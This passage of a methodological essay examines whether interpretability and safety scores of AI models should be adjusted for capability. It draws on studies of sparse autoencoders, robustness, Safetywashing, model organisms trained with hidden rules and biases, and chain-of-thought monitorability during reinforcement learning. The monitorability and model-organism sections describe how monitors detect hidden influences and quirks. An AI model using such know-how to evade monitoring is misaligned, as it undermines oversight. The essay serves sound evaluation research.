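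However, model size is a poor proxy for capability. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have similar numbers of parameters, but Qwen3-8B had about 200 times as much training text. Their transfer scores are 0.41 and 0.67, respectively. Controlling for parameter count treats these two models as nearly equal, so unsurprisingly it hardly changed the correlations.

For the last column, Holmström and colleagues used a more demanding test, shuffling the transfer scores only among models of the same family, which usually share an architecture and much of their training recipe. The neuron measure's correlation with transfer stayed at 0.84 after adjusting for size, but the measure showed no clear relationship with transfer within families. Its overall correlation probably reflects differences between families, such as how much of the training text was in languages other than English. OPT's training text was almost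 all English, and without the OPT models, the correlation falls to 0.64 for this measure and 0.78 for ILO.

The test within families can miss real relationships because each family has few models, and one family has only one. It also does not establish a cause for ILO. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that diverse training data could increase both sharing and transfer.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders at equal sparsity

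Researchers comparing sparse autoencoders can control for sparsity (the average number of features active at once) or for the error in reconstructing the model's activations. Allowing more active features generally reduces the error, so a comparison that controls for neither could favor a design merely because it was set to allow more or fewer active features.

Comparing designs at equal sparsity and at equal error can give different results. Suppose design A has an error of 10% with 50 active features, while design B has an error of 15% with 50 and needs 80 to reach 10%. A researcher comparing them at equal sparsity would use 50 active features for both, but one comparing them at equal error would use 50 for A and 80 for B. If features become harder to interpret as more of them are active, the comparison at equal error will be less favourable to B.

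Neither comparison is wrong. Researchers more or less choose sparsity in advance, so holding it fixed isolates the effect of the design at that sparsity. Error is a result of training, and holding it fixed is useful to someone who needs a certain reconstruction accuracy.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests, at equal sparsity, whether more interpretable autoencoders are also better for steering. To steer a model, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, which should push the output towards a concept such as cake. A language model then rates whether the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model, given a description of a feature, can predict which passages activate it.

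One study trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. It compared their interpretability and steering scores by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation across all 90 was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

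Comparing only autoencoders with similar sparsity reduced the average to 0.165, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The average conceals a wide range:

| Active features | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Only the correlation at 50 features is clearly different from zero. Some of the overall association therefore seems to come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. The average of 0.165 does not represent the sparsest or densest autoencoders. A regression with sparsity as a covariate would have the same problem unless the association could vary with sparsity. Each row also combines autoencoders for three language models, so differences between those models could still contribute to the correlations.

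Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed the language model's next-word predictions when amplified. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, out of a maximum of 2. They report that interpretability was then unrelated to usefulness, with a correlation of −0.07.

That correlation uses the percentage gain from selection, which is the improvement in steering score divided by the original score. For example, if one autoencoder improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the second is better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first one's is 200%. If interpretable autoencoders start with higher steering scores, dividing by those scores pushes the correlation between interpretability and gain downwards. The result therefore doesn't show whether interpretable autoencoders are still better for steering after selection.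 Correlating interpretability with the final scores would test that.

### The best case for residual scores

Residual scores have been used most successfully in research on how well image classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers with higher accuracy on a standard test nearly always had higher accuracy on a new test too. A training method could therefore appear to make a model robust to new images merely by making it more accurate in general.

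They defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy predicted from the standard one:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

The prediction $\beta$ comes from a straight line fitted to accuracies converted to log-odds. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicted 68% and 79%, their effective robustness would be +7 and −3 points. The first model is more robust in this sense, although the second classifies more of the new images correctly.

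This adjustment is unusually credible because both numbers are accuracies on similar tasks, the line was estimated from 78 ordinary models, and on one new test, ImageNetV2, it explained almost all the variation between them. By contrast, the twelve language models in Young's study scatter by about 11 points around the line that predicts acknowledgment from accuracy, so a residual of a few points there means little.

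Taori and colleagues also fitted the line only to models without any special method for improving robustness. This detail is important. If a researcher fits one line to all the models, it absorbs part of the method's effect whenever the method is related to performance. In standardised units, comparing residuals from such a line gives

$$\beta_{SX \cdot P}\,(1 - r_{XP}^2),$$

where $\beta_{SX \cdot P}$ is the coefficient on the method in a regression that includes performance. If that coefficient is 0.30 and the correlation between method and performance is 0.8, the residuals show an effect of only about 0.11. A residual interpretability score should therefore use a line from models trained without the method under study, or the researcher should use a regression with both variables.

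A method can have a positive residual without being useful. Models trained to resist deliberate tampering with images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst of these frames than ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and recommend that a method improve both effective and relative robustness.

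The same could happen with interpretability. The slope in Young's data is about 1.2, so a method that lowered accuracy by 10 points would be expected to lower the acknowledgment of hints by about 12. If it lowered acknowledgment by only 5, its residual would be about +7, even though the model had become less open about what influenced it.

### When the choice of test changes the verdict

The line also depends on which standard test the researcher uses. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the line was based on ImageNet accuracy, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was based on accuracy on a YFCC test. In each case, the models that looked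 more robust had not trained on the kind of data in the standard test. They did relatively badly on that test, so the line predicted low accuracy for them on the shifted data.

Shi and colleagues proposed predicting from both tests. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, the average effective robustness was 5.96 points when the prediction used ImageNet accuracy alone and 0.00 when it used both tests. Adding the second test also raised the share of variation that the predictions explained, from 22% to 98% on a set of artistic renderings.

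These LAION models were among those used to fit the prediction, which could have helped bring their average to zero. Shi and colleagues therefore tested models that were not used in the fit. For one set trained on LAION, the gain fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, so the fitting alone did not cause the change. Some other models still had a gain of several points.

The figure of 0.00 means only that the models did no better on the new images than their two accuracies predict. It excludes any benefit of LAION training that comes through higher accuracy on the LAION test.

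Interpretability researchers would find it harder to choose which exams to use. Language models differ in how much of their training concerned mathematics, code or general knowledge, so a residual based on one exam could favour models whose developers neglected that subject. Adding more exams would help if researchers knew what each model had trained on. Shi and colleagues note that their method needs this information, which developers often keep private. Each added exam also requires more models to estimate the prediction, and the problems of measurement error and overlap would remain.

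### Safety scores that rise with capability

The strongest reason for subtracting capability comes from a dispute about safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress if the safety test mostly tracks capability. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, giving more weight to tests that better separated the models, and calculated its rank correlation with several safety tests. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with higher scores meaning safer on every test.

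| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the tests they examined rose strongly with capability. They did not cover transparency because they saw no well-established tests for it, so the results don't show whether interpretability scores also rise with capability. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since then.

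Capability could produce a safety property, so a high correlation between the two isn't enough to support Ren and colleagues' inference that a test probably measures capability instead of a separate safety property. In their own results, more capable models have more knowledge useful for biological weapons and therefore score worse on safety. This negative correlation is about as strong as any in their table, but the knowledge is a real and important property, and they recommend measuring it. A strong positive correlation doesn't make a test worthless either.

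They have a better argument about where researchers should spend their time. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will improve it anyway, and safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. On this argument, the property may still be real and valuable. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, even calls it ideal to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability.

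Adjusted and unadjusted scores are therefore useful for different purposes. A funder who wants to know whether an interpretability project achieved more than ordinary progress would have needs a score that subtracts that progress. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well its staff can understand it, and has no reason to lower a model's score because its clarity came from greater capability.

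Even for the funder, a correlation across released models may be a bad estimate of ordinary progress. A reader of the post objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have done more safety work on newer models. Suppose that a later release date raises both capability and safety work by 0.8 in standardised units, and that safety work raises the safety score by 0.8. Capability and the score would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, even though capability had no effect on the score. Subtracting the score predicted from capability would remove some of the improvement that came from real safety work.

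One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point. The author thought the method makes most sense for models developed with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. That would reduce the problem with release dates but leave fewer models to compare.

Ren and colleagues prefer to avoid the adjustment altogether by designing tests that don't depend on capability. Their example is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. For a model that is right with probability $p$ when its confidence is $c$, a simplified version is

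$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two parts. The first measures calibration, and the second shrinks as an accurate model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but a model that is right 95% of the time and always 80% confident scores better, at 0.07, despite being badly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the calibration part.

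Dropping the second part needs no regression or sample of comparable models, and it doesn't rely on later researchers remembering to adjust. Ren and colleagues report that early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but that later studies went back to measures that didn't. But few interpretability scores have a formula that can be separated this way. The same-answer test of chain-of-thought faithfulness, for instance, has no term that researchers could remove to isolate faithfulness.

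## Experiments that retrain models or match their performance

Researchers who train their own models can choose what differs between them, which they can't do with models that companies have already released. Each way of doing this still leaves something uncontrolled:

| Design | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain each model by a second method | Starting model and behaviour to learn | Training method, performance and anything else the method changes |
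| Compare saved copies from one training run | Starting model and training data | Amount of training and performance |
| Repeat a training run | Data, architecture and settings | Random starting weights |
| Train on less data | Task and type of model | Amount of data and performance |
| Match models on performance | One measure of performance | Whatever the researchers changed to achieve the match |
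| Randomise a model's weights | Architecture and input text | Everything the model learned, including its performance |

### Eighty models with hidden rules

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues studied 80 model organisms that recommend whether to buy a car. Another team had trained each one to answer only yes or no, following a hidden rule about details such as the car's age, price and brand. Each rule is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of tests. The trees ranged from one to four tests deep, with 20 trees at each depth.

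The original team trained the organisms with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of each organism from the same starting model, Gemma 2 2B, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both versions had to follow the rule in at least 95% of test cases, but the retrained ones kept more general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the original organisms averaged 80% to 90% of the starting model's score, depending on the depth of the rule, and the retrained ones averaged 92% to 95%.

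Wang and colleagues then tried to recover the rules with nine methods. In eight of them, a language model received ten cars with the organism's answers, usually along with the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. A second language model used that rule to predict the organism's answers for 90 other cars, and the share it predicted correctly was the recovery score. The ninth method predicted the answer for each new car by copying the answer for the most similar of the ten cars. Results could vary a lot between runs (from 47% to 87% for one method on one organism), so the team ran each method five times, dropped the best and worst results, and averaged the rest.

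Rules were easier to recover from the more capable of the original organisms. For all eight methods that used a language model, recovery within each depth had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 with MT-Bench and with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A researcher might conclude that interpretability tools work better on capable models, and adjust the recovery scores for capability.

### A method that never examined the model

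One of the eight methods casts doubt on this conclusion. It used no interpretability tool, only the ten cars and the organism's answers. Those answers all followed the rule, so this information would have been the same whether or not the organism had kept its general knowledge. Yet the method's success rose with capability about as much as the other methods' did. Wang and colleagues measured each organism's MMLU score, its MT-Bench score, and how natural its reasoning and activations were. Beyond what depth explained, these four measures accounted for 8% of the variation in recovery by the answers-only method and 9% for the logit lens.

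The answers-only method, a negative control, revealed a hidden common cause, which Wang and colleagues identified as the rule's real complexity. Depth is a poor measure of complexity because the trees have random outcomes and some of their tests lead to the same answer either way. One rule of depth three depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. Another rule of the same depth depended on brand, number of seats and price, and average recovery was only 63%.

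As a better measure, they calculated the highest accuracy that any rule about a single detail could achieve. By this measure, simpler rules were easier to recover (correlations of 0.46 to 0.78 within each depth). Organisms with simpler rules also had higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores (0.36 and 0.34), probably because learning a simple rule does less damage to a model:

$$\text{capability} \leftarrow \text{simplicity of the rule} \rightarrow \text{recovery}.$$

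Wright's path rule gives a rough estimate of the correlation this could produce. For the answers-only method, simplicity correlated at 0.76 with recovery and 0.34 with MT-Bench, so recovery and MT-Bench would correlate at about 0.26 even with no other connection. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for single-detail accuracy, all the correlations with capability shrank towards zero, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

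Adjusting recovery for the rule worked, but adjusting it for capability would have removed only part of the influence of rule difficulty, because capability is a weak indicator of that difficulty. A researcher could instead subtract the answers-only score from each tool's score on the same organism to measure what the tool added. But no tool can add much when a rule is so simple that ten answers reveal it.

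### Comparing changes instead of levels

Because each rule had two organisms, Wang and colleagues could also test whether the organisms that gained the most capability from retraining became the easiest to interpret. Suppose that the recovery score for rule $i$ under training method $m$ is

$$S_{im} = a_i + c_m + b\,P_{im} + \text{noise},$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of the rule, $c_m$ is the effect of the training method other than through capability, and $P_{im}$ is the organism's capability. Subtracting the original organism's score from the retrained one's gives

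$$\Delta S_i = \Delta c + b\,\Delta P_i + \text{noise}.$$

The rule's effect $a_i$ cancels out. The average effect of switching methods, $\Delta c$, becomes the intercept, so the regression doesn't estimate how much the new method helped. It estimates $b$ by comparing organisms whose capability changed by different amounts.

Wang and colleagues regressed the change in recovery on the changes in all four measures, with a separate intercept for each depth. The table shows how much of the variation the four measures explained beyond what depth explained.

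| Method of recovering the rule | Added $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Circuit tracing | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Relevance scores for each detail | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.09 | 0.146 |
| Answers only (negative control) | 0.01 | 0.948 |

Four unrelated measures would add about 0.05 by chance, so the association in the negative control had disappeared. The other four methods added between 0.01 and 0.04.

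For the logit lens, gains in MMLU and MT-Bench both predicted better recovery, each with a standardised coefficient of 0.34. This result remained significant whichever organism was left out. The results for circuit tracing, which maps how a model's features influence one another, were less robust. Leaving out one organism could raise the p-value to 0.23, and the largest coefficient was for the naturalness of the activations, not for capability. Only the logit lens therefore has good evidence of a link with capability. Even for that tool, no measure correlated significantly with recovery when each was tested separately and the results were corrected for the number of tests.

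One organism illustrates the link. Its rule depended mostly on brand, and it usually rejected BMWs. Across six BMWs that it rejected, brand names appeared among the logit lens's ten top-ranked words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. The readouts led to a rule about price alone in four of five runs before retraining, and to a rule about brand and price in four of five runs after. Recovery rose from 56% to 76%, and the organism's MT-Bench score rose from 71% to 92% of the starting model's.

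### What subtraction leaves behind

Comparing changes removes the effect of a fixed property of a rule only if that property affects both versions equally. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison removes the effect of any fixed property, but their own results suggest that complexity affects the two versions differently. Between the shallowest and the deepest rules, MT-Bench scores fell by 10 percentage points for the original organisms and by 3 for the retrained ones. Complexity therefore affects the change in capability as well as its level. The separate intercepts remove average differences between depths, but rules of the same depth can still differ greatly in complexity.

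Suppose that two rules of the same depth have complexities of 1 and 3. Each unit of complexity lowers an organism's capability by 4 points under the original method and 1 point under DPO. It also lowers logit-lens recovery by 10 points under the original method and 6 under DPO. Retraining with DPO therefore raises capability by 3 points for the simpler rule and 9 for the more complex one, and raises recovery by 4 and 12 points. The gains in capability and recovery are correlated even though capability has no effect on recovery.

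The training settings are another possible source of bias. The default DPO settings worked for all 20 of the shallowest rules but for only 7 of the 20 deepest. For the other 13, Wang and colleagues had to weaken the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and sometimes also increase the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. These changes could affect both an organism's capability and how readable its activations are:

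$$\text{change in capability} \leftarrow \text{training settings} \rightarrow \text{change in recovery}.$$

The negative control can't rule this out, because the answers-only method uses answers that follow the rule regardless of the settings, while the logit lens uses activations, which the settings can alter. Such a control can therefore detect bias from a rule's difficulty, but not from how training changed the network internally.

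Wang and colleagues could test for both problems by repeating the regression on the 63 organisms that used the default settings and also controlling for single-detail accuracy. They acknowledge that their results are correlational and don't show that capability itself affects what interpretability tools find.

Subtraction also makes measurement error a bigger problem. Average gains in MMLU were only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at each depth, while a single MMLU score elsewhere in the paper has a margin of error of 0.8 points. The changes are noisy, so the weak results for the other tools don't show that capability is irrelevant to them.

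### When the training method affects both

Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study, which cover three quirks with up to seven training recipes each. Among organisms with the same quirk, the logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with MT-Bench when they applied the lens to the altered model's own activations. They found no clear correlation when they applied it to the difference from the original model's activations, or when they used a tool that describes activations in sentences.

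Most of the correlation seems to come from the training method. Nine organisms were trained with DPO and ten with supervised fine-tuning. A random DPO organism ranked above a random supervised fine-tuned one 90% of the time on MMLU, 88% on MT-Bench and 96% on the logit-lens score.

A researcher who wants to know whether capability makes a quirk more visible should therefore adjust for the training method, because it affects both capability and visibility. If the question is instead how switching to DPO affects visibility, adjusting for capability would be overcontrol, because DPO affects capability.

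A rough calculation shows how much the adjustment could matter. The published probabilities imply correlations of about 0.69 between method and MMLU and 0.80 between method and logit-lens score. Controlling for MMLU would reduce the coefficient on method from 0.80 to

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.69 \times 0.76}{1 - 0.69^2} \approx 0.53.$$

About a third of DPO's advantage would disappear, although a laboratory that switched to DPO would get the full advantage. The remaining 0.53 may not be the direct effect either, because how much training changes the weights could affect both capability and visibility.

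Adjusting for the method instead would reduce the correlation between MMLU and the logit-lens score from 0.76 to about 0.48, which is barely distinguishable from zero with only 19 organisms.

Wang and colleagues trained a third set of organisms, 163 models made to show biases in medical reasoning, and examined them with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. The direction of the link with capability depended on the bias. Among organisms with a racial bias, those with higher medical accuracy had more words related to the bias in their readouts (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with a gender or age bias, the models that were better at conversation had fewer such words (−0.40 and −0.49). A regression with a single slope for all three biases would therefore adjust some scores in the wrong direction.

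Wang and colleagues did match on accuracy in one part of this experiment, where they gave an auditing model ten sample answers from each organism and asked it to find the bias. They selected the samples so that biased and ordinary answers were about equally accurate. If the biased answers had all been wrong and the others all right, the auditor could have found the bias just by looking for what the mistakes had in common. This matching did not hold the organisms' capability fixed.

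### Checkpoints during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to study how monitorability changes during this process. They trained two small reasoning models on various combinations of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following problems.

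Their score comes from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}.$$

When the test uses hints, the true-positive rate is the share of hint-influenced answers in which the monitor detects the influence. The true-negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers in which it reports none. Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. A monitor that always reported influence would score 1 × 0 = 0.

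Xiong and colleagues estimate the true-positive rate as $q/R$, the ratio from OpenAI's hint-based evaluations. They estimate the true-negative rate as the geometric mean of two rates, one for answers given without the hint and one for answers that didn't follow the hint.

Capability can affect this score even if the monitor's real detection rate stays the same. Suppose the monitor detects 60% of the answers that a hint caused, but also reports influence in 20% of the answers that match the hint by coincidence. If the hint caused half of the matching answers, then $q$ is 0.40 and the estimated true-positive rate is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If it caused 90% of them, $q$ is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.62. More accurate models choose fewer wrong answers without a hint, so coincidences should be rarer for them and their scores may be lower for this reason alone.

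In most of the training runs, capability kept rising, while most of the gains in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 steps. The correlation between capability and monitorability varied across models and subjects. For the smaller model (1.5 billion parameters), it was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability is distinct from capability.

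These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion because the amount of training affects both quantities. Successive checkpoints are also very similar, so 20 checkpoints provide much less information than 20 separately trained models.

The comparisons between training runs are more useful, because Xiong and colleagues chose the data for each run. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code and science, its monitorability peaked at 0.542. Adding instruction-following problems raised the peak to 0.633. The smaller model's peak rose from 0.420 to 0.500. These differences estimate the total effect of adding the instruction-following data, so they need no adjustment for the models' final capability.

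In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems, varying either the difficulty of the problems or the maximum length of the model's responses in tokens (words or fragments of words). Several of the resulting models happened to finish with almost the same capability.

| Training problems | Maximum length | Average monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,096 tokens | 0.39 |
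| Mixed | 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| Mixed | 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
| Hard | 4,096 tokens | 0.21 |

The first four models had average capability scores between 39.7% and 41.4%, so capability is unlikely to explain much of the drop from 0.39 to 0.29. Longer responses barely changed capability, so adjusting for capability would make little difference to their estimated effect on monitorability.

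Unlike the others, the model trained on hard problems had a capability of only 33.0%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it found too few correct solutions for training to reinforce, which kept both its capability and its monitorability low. If they are right, adjusting for capability would hide part of the harm that training on hard problems does to monitorability.

### Equal accuracy with different explanations

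Repeating a training run with different random starting weights shows how much scores vary by chance. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, trained small networks to classify collections of 250 items, such as cells. In the simplest task, the networks had to detect whether a collection contained any items of a certain type. They gave each item an attention weight, which people often treat as a measure of its importance. The researchers had built the collections, so they knew which items mattered and could score how well the weights picked them out, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

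In one experiment, each of the five best configurations was trained 100 times. On the simplest version of the task, every network reached 100% accuracy on the validation data, but the best and worst explanation scores differed by 0.74 in one configuration and by 0.13 even in the most consistent one. When a collection contained the relevant type, about half of its items were of that type, so a network could presumably classify the collection from the average of its items, without giving more weight to the relevant ones.

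Adjusting for accuracy would change nothing here, because accuracy didn't vary. These networks are simple and old, but the result shows that comparing one model from each of two training methods can mislead, even if the two are equally accurate. The difference between their scores could be due to their starting weights, so researchers need several runs of each method. Haab and colleagues also found that combining the attention weights of 20 networks made poor explanations less common, reducing their rate on one task from 42.3% to zero.

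Even models that make identical predictions can have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 pairwise comparisons of such models on 24 datasets. In more than a third of them, the explanations identified different input variables as important. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in model type, such as between a linear model and a decision tree.

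In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) tried to vary accuracy by training classifiers on progressively smaller samples from 25 datasets. They then tested how consistently the explanations ranked the most important variables when they repeated the training on new samples. More accurate models had more consistent rankings. However, the amount of data probably affected both accuracy and consistency, because small samples differ more from one another than large ones do. Less data could therefore make the rankings less consistent even if accuracy had no effect. A method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would also get a perfect consistency score, so consistency doesn't show that an explanation is truthful.

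### Matching on prediction error or on width

The sparse model in *Sparse Transformer* was more interpretable than ordinary models matched to it on prediction error or on width. These models belong to a set of 35, which the researchers trained with seven different widths and five settings for the number of neurons that can be active at once. Prediction error across the set approximately follows the formula

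$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is proportional to the width and $K$ is the number of active neurons in each layer. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the error, and a model has to be about 2.3 times as wide to compensate.

The sparse model was eight times as wide as the ordinary model that matched its prediction error, so the two models differ in width as well as sparsity. This comparison is useful for someone who wants the most interpretable model at a given level of performance. Comparing models of equal width lets prediction error vary and estimates the total effect of sparsity at that width.

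The sparse model leads by 0.26 in the first comparison and 0.20 in the second. Both leads are much larger than the margins of error, so the choice of match doesn't change the conclusion that sparsity helps. But those margins account only for variation from the choice of neurons to test. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

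### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any interpretability score it gets cannot be due to its performance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the autoencoders' features automatically, using a language model's descriptions of them.

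The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers representing each word in the trained model's input with random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' high scores therefore probably reflect patterns in ordinary text that survive random processing. For example, a feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about language.

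Adjusting trained models' scores for performance wouldn't solve this problem, because this part of the score doesn't depend on performance. Comparing each trained model with a random copy is more informative, although two models with similar scores can still have different kinds of features. In the later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words than those of the random copies, which remained tied to one or a few words.

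The random copies also provide evidence about the direct effect of model size. Larger models had higher scores, whether trained or random. The random copies predict text very badly at every size, so better performance can't explain why the larger random copies scored higher. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific in larger autoencoders, which they used for the larger models. A researcher who had only the trained models might have attributed the whole increase to capability. But the direct effect of size could differ among models that perform well, and trained models outscored random ones by more at small sizes.

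*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones without changing the language model, so the model's performance stays fixed. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. The researchers also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic version of this test, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the others 7% to 9%.
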